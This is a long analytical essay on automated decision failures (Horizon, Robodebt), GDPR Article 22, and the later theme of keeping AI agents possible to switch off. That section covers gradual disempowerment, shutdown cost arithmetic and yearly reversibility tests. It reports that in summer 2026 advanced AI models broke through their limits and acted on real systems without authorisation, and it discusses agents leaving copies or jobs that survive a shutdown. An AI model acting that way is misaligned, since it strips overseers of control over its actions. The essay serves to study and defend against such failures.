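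The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but in practice the defendant had to find a fault in a system whose error records were held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. At her trial in 2010, Seema Misra blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000. A memo about a bug that changed branch balances had reached a Post Office lawyer days earlier, but the defence never saw it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

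Even a very reliable computer can be wrong in most of the cases that reach court. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 sets of accounts a year, and one set in 1,000 contains a false shortfall. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If thieves cause another 60, two-thirds of the shortfalls investigators see are false, although the software gets 99.9 per cent of accounts right. Investigators looked only at branches with shortfalls, so Horizon's good record elsewhere was weak evidence about those cases.

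*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), by the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists, proposes that anyone relying on a computer record should first have to disclose the system's known bugs, error logs and audit results. A court would ask for more proof only if these raised a doubt. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice invited views on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested exempting breathalyser readings and ordinary text messages from any change, which is sensible, because prosecutors would otherwise have to prove that the same simple device works in thousands of separate drink-driving cases.

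### Convictions and redress

The public inquiry's chairman, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, he estimated that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* instead reports about 1,000 prosecutions, of which 50 to 60 failed, and says 236 people went to prison. Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

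Williams concluded that senior and junior staff knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors. Yet he said the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). That volume of the inquiry's report dealt with the victims' suffering and compensation, and Williams left most questions of blame for later.

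The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 the Post Office settled with 555 of them for about £58 million, most of which went on their legal costs. Days later, a High Court judge ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. Courts then began overturning convictions one by one, so slowly that in May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds at once.

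That law did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports delays in reviewing those cases.

About 10,000 people could claim compensation when Williams reported, and the government had paid out more than £1 billion. People with overturned convictions can take a fixed £600,000, and many of those who lost money without being convicted can take £75,000. Either group can ask for a full assessment instead. People who take a fixed sum avoid another dispute over evidence, but those with the largest losses still face one. Williams criticised the Post Office's "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to these claims. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation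 scandal*, argues that the process is still slow and hostile, and blames the organisation more than its lawyers.

The criminal courts are unlikely to deal with this quickly either. Police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution by the spring of 2026. They hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that that date could slip by up to five years unless the team nearly doubles in size.

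### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a mistake that anyone could check with simple arithmetic, unlike Horizon's bugs, which were hard for an outsider to find. Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every two weeks, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only totals for longer periods. If these didn't match what a person had reported, and the person didn't resolve the difference, the welfare agency spread the total evenly over the fortnights and used the result to demand repayment.

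Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman has no work for half the year and correctly claims the full amount. She then finds a job paying $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $0 | $2,000 |
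| What she claimed | $500 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit allowed on the average | $50 | Not relevant |
| False overpayment | $450 | $0 |

Although she owes nothing, the software would calculate a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850. The 10 per cent penalty that the agency often added would bring the demand to $6,435.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but hardly any recipients did. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, fewer than 3 per cent of people on youth payments had a stable income through the year, as did about 5 per cent of those on the unemployment benefit Newstart. Among the rest, more than 80 per cent had periods when their income was more than $200 a fortnight above or below their average.

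The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might have to find payslips several years old. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2023), the letters didn't explain how the agency had calculated the debt. One shift worker told a Senate committee that she had never known her next pay in advance and that officials had told her to guess. They later sent her a huge debt. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) reports her saying that she gave them some payslips but that this changed nothing.

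Automation exposed far more people to this. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each year, and these had probably yielded most of the real overpayments, according to passages of the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

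The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected about A$721 million of this, SBS News' *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports.

### Why nobody stopped it for four years

The Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports the commission's finding that the scheme caused at least three known suicides. According to its summary, Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the commission also asked why the usual checks had failed. These included government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (who investigates complaints about federal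 agencies) and the Information Commissioner.

The tribunal is the most instructive, because it often reached the right answer. In 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled several times that an averaged income could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal these rulings to a higher level of the tribunal, which would have had to decide them in public. It corrected the individual cases and kept sending the same kind of notice to other people. Carney now argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that individual rights alone can't prevent a repetition and that remedies must address whole systems.

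The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation depended on what officials told him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that one official intentionally misled that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for cabinet in 2015. The Anti-Corruption Commission found corrupt conduct by two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but sent neither to prosecutors because some of the key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial.

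The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when a court challenge was about to succeed. A refund announced the next year returned most of the money, and a first settlement added A$112 million in compensation. A judge approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), an average of A$3,800 each.

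The same report puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include cancelled debts as well as payouts, since the unlawful debts and both settlements add up to about that much. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the compensation is due before the end of 2026 and that the government plans to exempt it from tax. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that financed the case has appealed over its own share.

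### What appeals miss

Suppose an agency sends out 500,000 notices and 2 per cent of them, or 10,000, are wrong. If a tenth of the people who receive a wrong notice appeal successfully, 1,000 get their money back and the other 9,000 do not.

The agency's own figures would understate its errors, because only 1,000 of its 500,000 notices, or 0.2 per cent, would be overturned on appeal, a tenth of the real error rate. The people who don't appeal are also unlikely to be a random group. Someone who reads English poorly, has moved house or is ill is less likely to meet a deadline, and a person who owes $300 may decide that appealing isn't worth the effort.

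If staff checked 1,000 randomly chosen notices before sending any, they would expect to find 20 errors. Checking 150 would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At an hour per notice, one person could check 1,000 in about six months, and a team of ten could do it in less than three weeks.

A check can fail if staff look only at the data the software used. Someone who repeated Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 would have found no mistakes. Checkers need separate evidence, such as payslips from the employer. They should also reach their own answer before they see the machine's, because people tend to defer to automated answers (automation bias).

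### Designing for correction

The agency can decide before it samples a batch how many errors will make it hold the batch back. Suppose it tolerates errors in 0.5 per cent of notices, and holds the whole batch if 1,000 checks find ten or more. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, it will hold a batch needlessly about 3 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 2 per cent, it will hold the batch more than 99 per cent of the time. Managers who set the limit after seeing the result will be tempted to find a reason to send the notices anyway.

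The agency should also have to prove each debt. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a law and technology research centre, told the Robodebt Royal Commission that the burden of proof "should clearly lie with the decision-making entity". Under that rule, Robodebt officials would have had to get pay records for the right fortnights, which they had the legal power to do, before demanding money. Some people would keep money they weren't due because the records no longer exist or cost more to obtain than the debt is worth, but that loss would be spread over all taxpayers.

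Reviewers need the power to change a decision. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that reviewers in some newer Australian programmes can only order another assessment by the system. If that is right, a mistake in the rules would produce the same answer again. Reviewers also need time. If 5 per cent of the people who get those 500,000 notices ask for a review and each review takes two hours, the agency needs 50,000 hours, or about 33 full-time reviewers for a year. With only ten reviewers, some people would wait more than three years, so the agency should not collect a debt while someone is disputing it.

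The agency might stop sending notices whenever reviewers overturn more than a fifth of the cases they decide in a month. This reversal rate can overstate the share of notices that are wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. If 1,250 people appeal and 1,000 win, the reversal rate is 80 per cent even if only 2 per cent of all notices are wrong. But 1,000 people with the same valid complaint are still a good reason to pause and investigate. An agency could keep the rate down by delaying hard cases or quietly settling them, so settlements should count toward the limit, and someone outside the agency should do the counting.

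The effects of stopping an automated system depend on what it decides. If the agency pauses debt notices for a month, it gets some money a month late, but if it pauses benefits, people can't pay their rent. When the agency stops automated benefit decisions, it therefore has to continue payments at the last correct rate.

Once staff have found one mistake, good records let them find other cases of it. For each decision, the agency needs to keep the input data, the version of the rules and the result. Suppose all 20 errors in the sample involve people who started a job halfway through the year. Staff can then search for everyone else in that position, rerun the corrected calculation and refund all 10,000, including the 9,000 who never appealed. Keeping so much personal data for years is a privacy risk, so the agency would have to limit who can see it.

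The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* adds that the commission wanted agencies to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Progress has been slow for a problem that cost billions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* page describes a public consultation on the framework, which drew over 40 submissions.

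### What GDPR Article 22 adds

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their own side and contest the result.

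This would help someone whose loan application is refused by a bank's computer, and it gives the bank a reason to employ people who can reconsider the decision. The EU's highest court has also interpreted it broadly. In 2023 it ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so the agency can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the lender made the final decision. In 2025 it ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how such a decision was made in their case.

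The word "solely" still seriously limits Article 22. European regulators say that rubber-stamping a result doesn't count as human involvement, but an outsider can rarely tell how carefully an official read a file. Article 22 would have done little for the subpostmasters even if it had existed in time, because the decisions that ruined them were made by investigators, lawyers and juries who believed the computer. Governments can also use the third exception, for which the article leaves the safeguards to the authorising law.

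More importantly, Article 22 helps people who know something is wrong and are prepared to object. It doesn't require the agency to check a sample, stop after repeated reversals or correct the other 9,000 cases. Article 14 of the EU AI Act wouldn't fill this gap for a fixed rule like Robodebt's, because the Act probably wouldn't cover it. Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most of the automated decisions that the article restricted, provided people can learn of them, contest them and get a human to intervene. It keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

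### How human officials compare

None of this would favour human officials if they made as many mistakes, and some plainly do. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared American immigration judges who heard similar asylum cases. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building to 88 per cent. They can't both have been right, and applicants had no say in which judge heard their case.

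*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) directly compares New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and at the time they were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant wouldn't return to court. The researchers trained the algorithm to predict that risk using cases from 2008 to 2013, and tested it on cases it hadn't seen.

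The researchers could not know whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges were much stricter than others. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants a lenient judge released, let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was as strict as a harsher judge, and compare its results with that judge's.

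The algorithm could have cut missed court dates by an estimated 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed an estimated 42 per cent fewer people with no more missed dates. It could have done this while also reducing racial disparities. The judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released didn't return to court.

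The study only simulated bail decisions on old cases, and judges may have cared about something the algorithm didn't measure, such as a defendant's children. Still, the study is good evidence that a well-tested algorithm can outperform experienced officials at a narrow task. Robodebt was an unfair example of what automation can do, because it replaced a sound manual method with a faulty calculation that nobody had tested against real pay records.

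Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically improve a good algorithm's decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. When they overruled it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better. An agency should therefore check a sample of its reviewers' reversals as well as its software's decisions, and find out what the best reviewers notice.

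Automated mistakes are also easier to correct all at once if the agency admits them. The Miami judges left no formula that anyone could rerun, so lawyers would have to reopen and reargue each case. Robodebt applied one wrong rule to everyone. Once the Australian government accepted in 2020 that the rule was wrong, it could search its database for debts that relied on averaging, and it announced refunds for 470,000 of them without waiting for people to appeal.

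## Keeping AI systems possible to switch off

Australia's welfare agency could stop averaging incomes in 2019 because the rest of its work didn't depend on that calculation. Payments still went out, and staff could still check files by hand, as they had before 2015. If the agency had instead handed the whole job to AI agents, from answering claimants to paying them, it might have found the same mistake but been unable to switch the agents off, because no one else could have made that week's payments.

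### What AI agents add to older automation

As Bainbridge observed, older automation leaves unexpected problems to people, so people were the natural fallback. An AI agent might be able to handle such problems too. If a tank were emptying on a dry day, the agent could work out why by reading the maintenance log and comparing pressures along the pipe, then message a contractor and order a part, all without being programmed to take those steps. If it does this well for a few years, a water company has less reason to employ the people who used to handle these problems and who would have kept the service going without the agent.

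Agents can also act outside the tasks people give them. In several incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, advanced AI models broke through their limits and acted on real systems without specific authorisation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

The worst thing an AI agent could do depends on every system it can reach, whereas a faulty engine governor can only open or close the valve it is attached to. The owner therefore has to judge the agent's risk by its permissions rather than its assigned task. "Off" is also harder to define for an agent, because it may have placed orders, scheduled jobs for next week or started other agents, and all of these can continue after someone stops the original program.

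Few owners have gone this far, judging by the Bank of England's latest survey, so most of what follows is argument about the future, with little direct evidence for or against it.

### Gradual disempowerment, step by step

According to the older argument about dependence, people would come to rely on machines too heavily to turn them off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about the opposite relationship, in which institutions no longer rely on people. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

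1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI systems become better or cheaper at the work, and competitors overtake anyone who keeps using people.
4. Institutions that don't need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less to bargain with.
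5. The changes reinforce each other. Companies use their money to influence governments, for example, and governments then write rules that make those companies richer.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and each one could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

The second step is easiest to see in the economy. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. A café serves people because they can pay, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. If wages shrank to a small share of income, businesses would sell to whoever had money instead of to workers.

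Competition could speed up the third step. A firm that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few such obligations for software. People may also stop learning a job before machines can do it. If a twenty-year-old expects software to run water pumps by 2035, she won't train as a pump technician. The water company then can't find technicians, so it automates sooner than planned.

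For the fourth step, Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments need less tax from citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. Governments also depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order, and this check would weaken if machines did their work. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy, would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

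The fourth step is the least certain. Norway has a lot of oil money and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Most pensioners don't work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. Voting can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least when they are a minority and the workers who support them expect to retire too. No country has tested whether voting would still protect people if almost nobody's labour were needed.

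People might not notice the change. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people grow richer while their share of influence falls, and a severe one in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The researchers discuss some ways to slow the process but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

### Which steps the critique reaches

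Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. History suggests that people would resist the slide towards disaster more than they do in that account. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

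Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union regulates employment and AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. Countries would therefore adopt AI at different speeds and for different purposes. People who expect very powerful AI may react before it exists, and their reaction could change what companies build. He calls this a "social singularity".

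This is a good objection to the third, fifth and sixth steps. Competition pushes firms to replace people only within rules that governments can change, and a loss of influence in one country need not spread to every other. The objection hardly affects the second and fourth steps, because a riot doesn't make an institution depend on its workers again.

Some of Jedlička's examples also support the opposing view. He accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. American screenwriters did better in 2023, when their strike won limits on how studios could use AI, but the studios still needed writers. Employers don't have to give in to a strike by people whose work they no longer need. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, and evidence that people will resist doesn't show that they will resist in time. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the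 gradual path "for an extended period" before unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

Even if voters persuade a government to switch off the AI systems that run the water supply or the banks, it can do so only if those services can work without them.

### Why a bearable stoppage matters

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that preparing society for a shutdown makes leaders more likely to order one. To stop a dangerous AI system that has spread beyond one site, authorities might have to shut down data centres, networks or, at worst, electricity. Hospitals and food suppliers use the same networks and power stations, and leaders who expect a shutdown to cause a catastrophe may hesitate until it is too late.

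He sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts major infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions or cutting parts of the network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown, including power, and could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. His rule is to use a response only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. Anything that makes it less harmful to stop AI systems therefore justifies stopping them in less damaging incidents.

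Gruetzemacher doesn't test the claim about how leaders behave against history, but the Boeing 737 MAX gives it some support. When regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, fewer than 400 were in service, and airlines could fly other aircraft. American regulators still waited until three days after the second crash, later than most other countries. If every airliner had been a MAX, grounding them would have stopped air travel, and regulators would surely have demanded much stronger evidence first.

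In a footnote, Gruetzemacher narrows the claim to cases where an AI system is working against people. For accidents, such as several AI systems reacting to each other too fast, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, which trip without anyone's permission. The narrower claim seems too modest, because people still have to approve the breaker and choose its limit beforehand. A government that can't bear a stoppage will set the limit so high that the breaker hardly ever trips.

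He also wants a broken circuit breaker to leave the AI system disconnected. That is right for an agent that buys advertising, but it would be dangerous for one that runs a hospital's oxygen supply, unless a simpler controller takes over at once.

After a shutdown, the authorities have to find and remove any copies the system has left of itself and any jobs it has waiting to run, or switching everything back on will restore the danger. Gruetzemacher calls this threat neutralization. The longer it takes, the more harm the stoppage does, so he suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" while the checks continue. He doesn't explain how anyone would detect and confirm the danger, although a leader can't weigh up a shutdown without some idea of how likely the danger is.

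### How dependence reverses the decision

Suppose experts tell a government that an AI system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a £100 billion loss. Switching it off for three days would let engineers find and remove the fault. The government should do so if:

chance of disaster × size of loss × chance that the shutdown prevents it > days off × cost per day

If the shutdown is certain to work, the left side is 0.05 × £100 billion, or £5 billion. When businesses and public services can mostly manage without the system, a three-day shutdown costs £3 billion, at £1 billion a day, so the government should switch the system off.

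A few years later, the system has the same fault and the experts give the same odds, but many more services now depend on it. Switching it off for one day would cost £4 billion, and for three days £12 billion. On these figures, the government should leave the system running, even though the danger has not changed.

| Cost per day off | Cost of three days | Lowest chance of disaster that justifies stopping |
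|---|---|---|
| £0.5 billion | £1.5 billion | 1.5% |
| £1 billion | £3 billion | 3% |
| £2 billion | £6 billion | 6% |
| £4 billion | £12 billion | 12% |

The decision whether to switch the system off changes once a day without it costs about £1.67 billion. If the cost starts at £1 billion and grows by a fifth each year, it passes that point within three years. This can happen without anyone deciding that it should, because each service that connects to the system adds only a little to the cost.

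The example assumes that the possible loss stays at £100 billion, but it may grow too, because a system that runs more services can damage more of them. If both the loss and the daily cost of stopping rose fourfold, stopping would prevent an expected loss of £20 billion at a cost of £12 billion, so the government should still stop. Greater dependence reverses the decision only if the cost of stopping grows faster than the harm that stopping would prevent.

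The calculation also depends on how likely the shutdown is to work. If it had only a 50% chance, it would save £2.5 billion on average, so the government shouldn't order it even at £1 billion a day.

Leaders also have to accept false alarms. At a 5 per cent chance, 19 of every 20 such shutdowns would turn out to have been unnecessary. At £3 billion each, 20 shutdowns would cost £60 billion and prevent one £100 billion loss, so they would be worthwhile. At £12 billion each, they would cost £240 billion, more than the loss they prevented. Even when the shutdowns are worthwhile overall, a minister who orders four needless ones may lose office before ordering a fifth.

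Suppose a fallback could bring the daily cost of being without the system back from £4 billion to £1 billion, and such a warning comes once every ten years. Without the fallback, the government keeps the system on and accepts an average loss of £5 billion per warning. With it, the government shuts the system down at a cost of £3 billion, which saves £2 billion a decade, or £200 million a year. If the system also breaks down for three days once a decade for ordinary reasons, the fallback saves another £9 billion, or £900 million a year. An owner can therefore have good reason to pay for a fallback without believing that AI systems will ever resist control.

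### Resilience, or limits on what people build and delegate

The policy disagreement is mostly about whether resilience is enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risk in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. They oppose drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable AI, because such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

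*AI as Normal Technology* describes a future in which control stays "primarily in the hands of people and organizations" and more and more jobs consist of controlling AI. This would give some protection against step four of the disempowerment argument, since institutions would still need people. But those jobs sound a lot like the ones Bainbridge studied, in which people watch a machine and slowly lose the skill to take over from it. Narayanan and Kapoor present this future as the middle of the range of possible outcomes. Their case is strongest if change is slow, because that gives owners time to learn from small failures.

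The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives resilience a smaller role, as one layer of protection alongside safer models and careful companies, so that society doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which reviews the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. It divides resilience into the abilities to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards.

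There is hardly any evidence on whether particular resilience measures work against harm from AI, and most of the paper's examples come from other fields. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, for instance, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. The paper also reports a shortage of money. The UK's AI Security Institute had awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience to AI is only one of the causes that money will support. No single company has much reason to pay for resilience, because the benefits go to everyone.

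AI may help, for example by finding security holes so that owners can close them. But attackers can use the same tools, and an owner who relies on one AI system to cope with the loss of another may lose both if they share a supplier.

Others think resilience can't replace limits. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* accepts that the summer's incidents did no significant damage, but warns that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The responses it lists include Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to "ban superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

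Under the formula above, making a shutdown less disruptive achieves nothing if the shutdown has no chance of working. Gruetzemacher accepts that some situations would be impossible to recover from. He wants engineers to prevent them with physical safeguards, such as power stations that people can shut down by hand and robots that stop unless people regularly renew their permission to operate. He prefers this to slowing AI development because he thinks it is politically easier. But the safeguards would have to be in place almost everywhere before they were needed, and he isn't sure which organisation could manage that.

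Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy it and nobody can switch off all the copies. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that publicly released models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Limits can work before a model is released, but afterwards society mostly has to cope with the effects. Public release also benefits individual owners, who can keep running a copy if a supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws its service.

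Limits have drawbacks. If a government allowed only two companies to build advanced models, for example, shared failures would be more likely. The people who set limits can also misjudge where the danger lies.

How fast trouble would develop and whether anyone could repair the damage matter more here than whether AI is "normal". Resilience is the better tool when people can notice and repair the harm, but it is a poor substitute for not building the system, or not giving it the task, when nobody could reverse the harm. A water company has no say over what AI companies build, but it can refuse to let an agent change the chlorine dose, even if the larger argument about AI is unsettled.

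### Whether to open services to AI agents

An owner also has to decide whether to let other people's agents in. Customers may want their own AI agents to pay bills, move appointments or report leaks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposed shared tools for this, including ways to link an agent's actions to a responsible person and to undo them. In Singapore, Bengio and colleagues set out ten principles for managing agents, which also include traceable identity and the ability to interrupt an agent. They caution that methods for handling many agents at once are still at the research stage.

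Suppose a bank lets 100,000 customers each use an agent to make payments. An identity check links each agent to a customer, so the bank knows who is responsible, and a rate limit caps each agent's spending at £200 a day. But if all the agents run on the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, they could together spend £20 million before the bank reacts.

The bank therefore needs to know which model each agent uses, and to set a limit for each model as well as for each customer. With a limit of £500,000 an hour for the faulty model, six hours of mistakes would cost at most £3 million. If the bank also held agents' payments for 24 hours before sending them, it could cancel all of them, though the plumber would wait a day for her money. Some acts can't be undone. A pharmacist can't take back a medicine that someone has swallowed, and nobody can make a stranger forget a medical record.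 The service needs a person's approval before acts like these.

Easier access probably increases dependence. If agents handle most requests cheaply, the owner will be tempted to close the telephone line, and customers without an agent will have to get one. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread, and Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* summarize the policy as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". Diffusion can undermine resilience if each new user becomes unable to manage without the system.

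But keeping agents out may not be possible. Customers can have an agent fill in forms on the ordinary website, where the owner may not be able to tell it from a person. If agents cause trouble there, the owner may have to close the website to everyone. If agents have a separate interface, the owner can switch it off and leave the website open to people. A separate interface also lets the owner count how much of the work comes through agents, which nobody can do while agents and people use the same website.

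The most important factor is whether the other entrance could handle the urgent requests if agents were turned away. Suppose a water company gets 10,000 requests a day, 9,000 of them from agents, and its staff can handle 2,000 by telephone. If it turns the agents away, 8,000 requests a day go unanswered. But if only 1,500 of the 10,000 are urgent, such as burst pipes and homes without water, the staff can answer all of those and let the billing questions wait. The company could safely let agents handle an even larger share, provided that it keeps enough staff for the urgent calls and can identify them.

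Opening a service to agents on these terms is better than leaving them to work out their own ways to access it. The owner should make funding for human users' access a condition of the plan from the start, because closing that access to save money will become more tempting every year.

### Yearly tests of reversibility

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way back to meaningful influence. An owner can check each year whether its own way back still works:

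| Question | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything stop? | Stop every agent in one district, then watch for jobs they scheduled and other agents they started | Anything still acts after the agreed time |
| Can the person on duty order it? | Ask them to do so on a Sunday night | They have to ring someone first, or don't have access |
| Can the service continue? | Run a withdrawal test without the agents | The disruption exceeds the impact tolerance |
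| Can something else do the work? | Move one task to another supplier or to older software | The move takes longer than staff can cope by hand |
| Can staff undo mistakes? | Pick 100 recent actions at random and try to reverse them on a copy of the records | More than an agreed number can't be reversed |
| What would stopping cost? | Work out the cost of a day without agents at the busiest time of year | The cost has risen more than the board approved |

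The third test should reflect how long a real stoppage might last. A crew can cover one night with overtime, but after a serious incident the owner has to find the cause before switching the agents back on. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. If the owner can't manage a test of more than a few days, it should at least calculate how many staff it would need for a month.

Even if staff reverse all 100 randomly sampled actions in the fifth test, as many as 3 per cent of all the agents' actions could still be irreversible (at 95 per cent confidence). That could be 300 actions a month for agents that take 10,000. The owner should separately check the few kinds of action that could do the most harm, because a random sample may contain none of them.

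Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measurements for whole economies, such as the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount these systems spend without supervision. Owners could report both figures to their regulator. Without such reports, a government would find it hard to estimate what a day's shutdown would cost, which it needs to know when deciding whether to order one.

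The direction of the results can matter more than a pass. Suppose the water company has installed float switches at its stations and uses agents to diagnose faults and send out crews. These are its first two yearly tests:

| Measure | Company's limit | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the agents' last action | 4 hours | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| Cost of a day without agents | £500,000 | £100,000 | £250,000 |
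| Staff who have done the work by hand that year | At least 18 | 48 | 34 |
| Actions reversed, out of 100 | At least 90 | 97 | 96 |

The company passes every test in both years. But if it keeps losing 14 practised staff a year, it will have 20 next year and 6 the year after. The agents also take much longer to stop, because they now book repairs through a contractor's agents, which keep running after the company's own have stopped. The board could give its agents no new tasks until the contractor accepts the same stop order, and have staff diagnose faults by hand for one week a month. Customers would notice slower repairs in those weeks.
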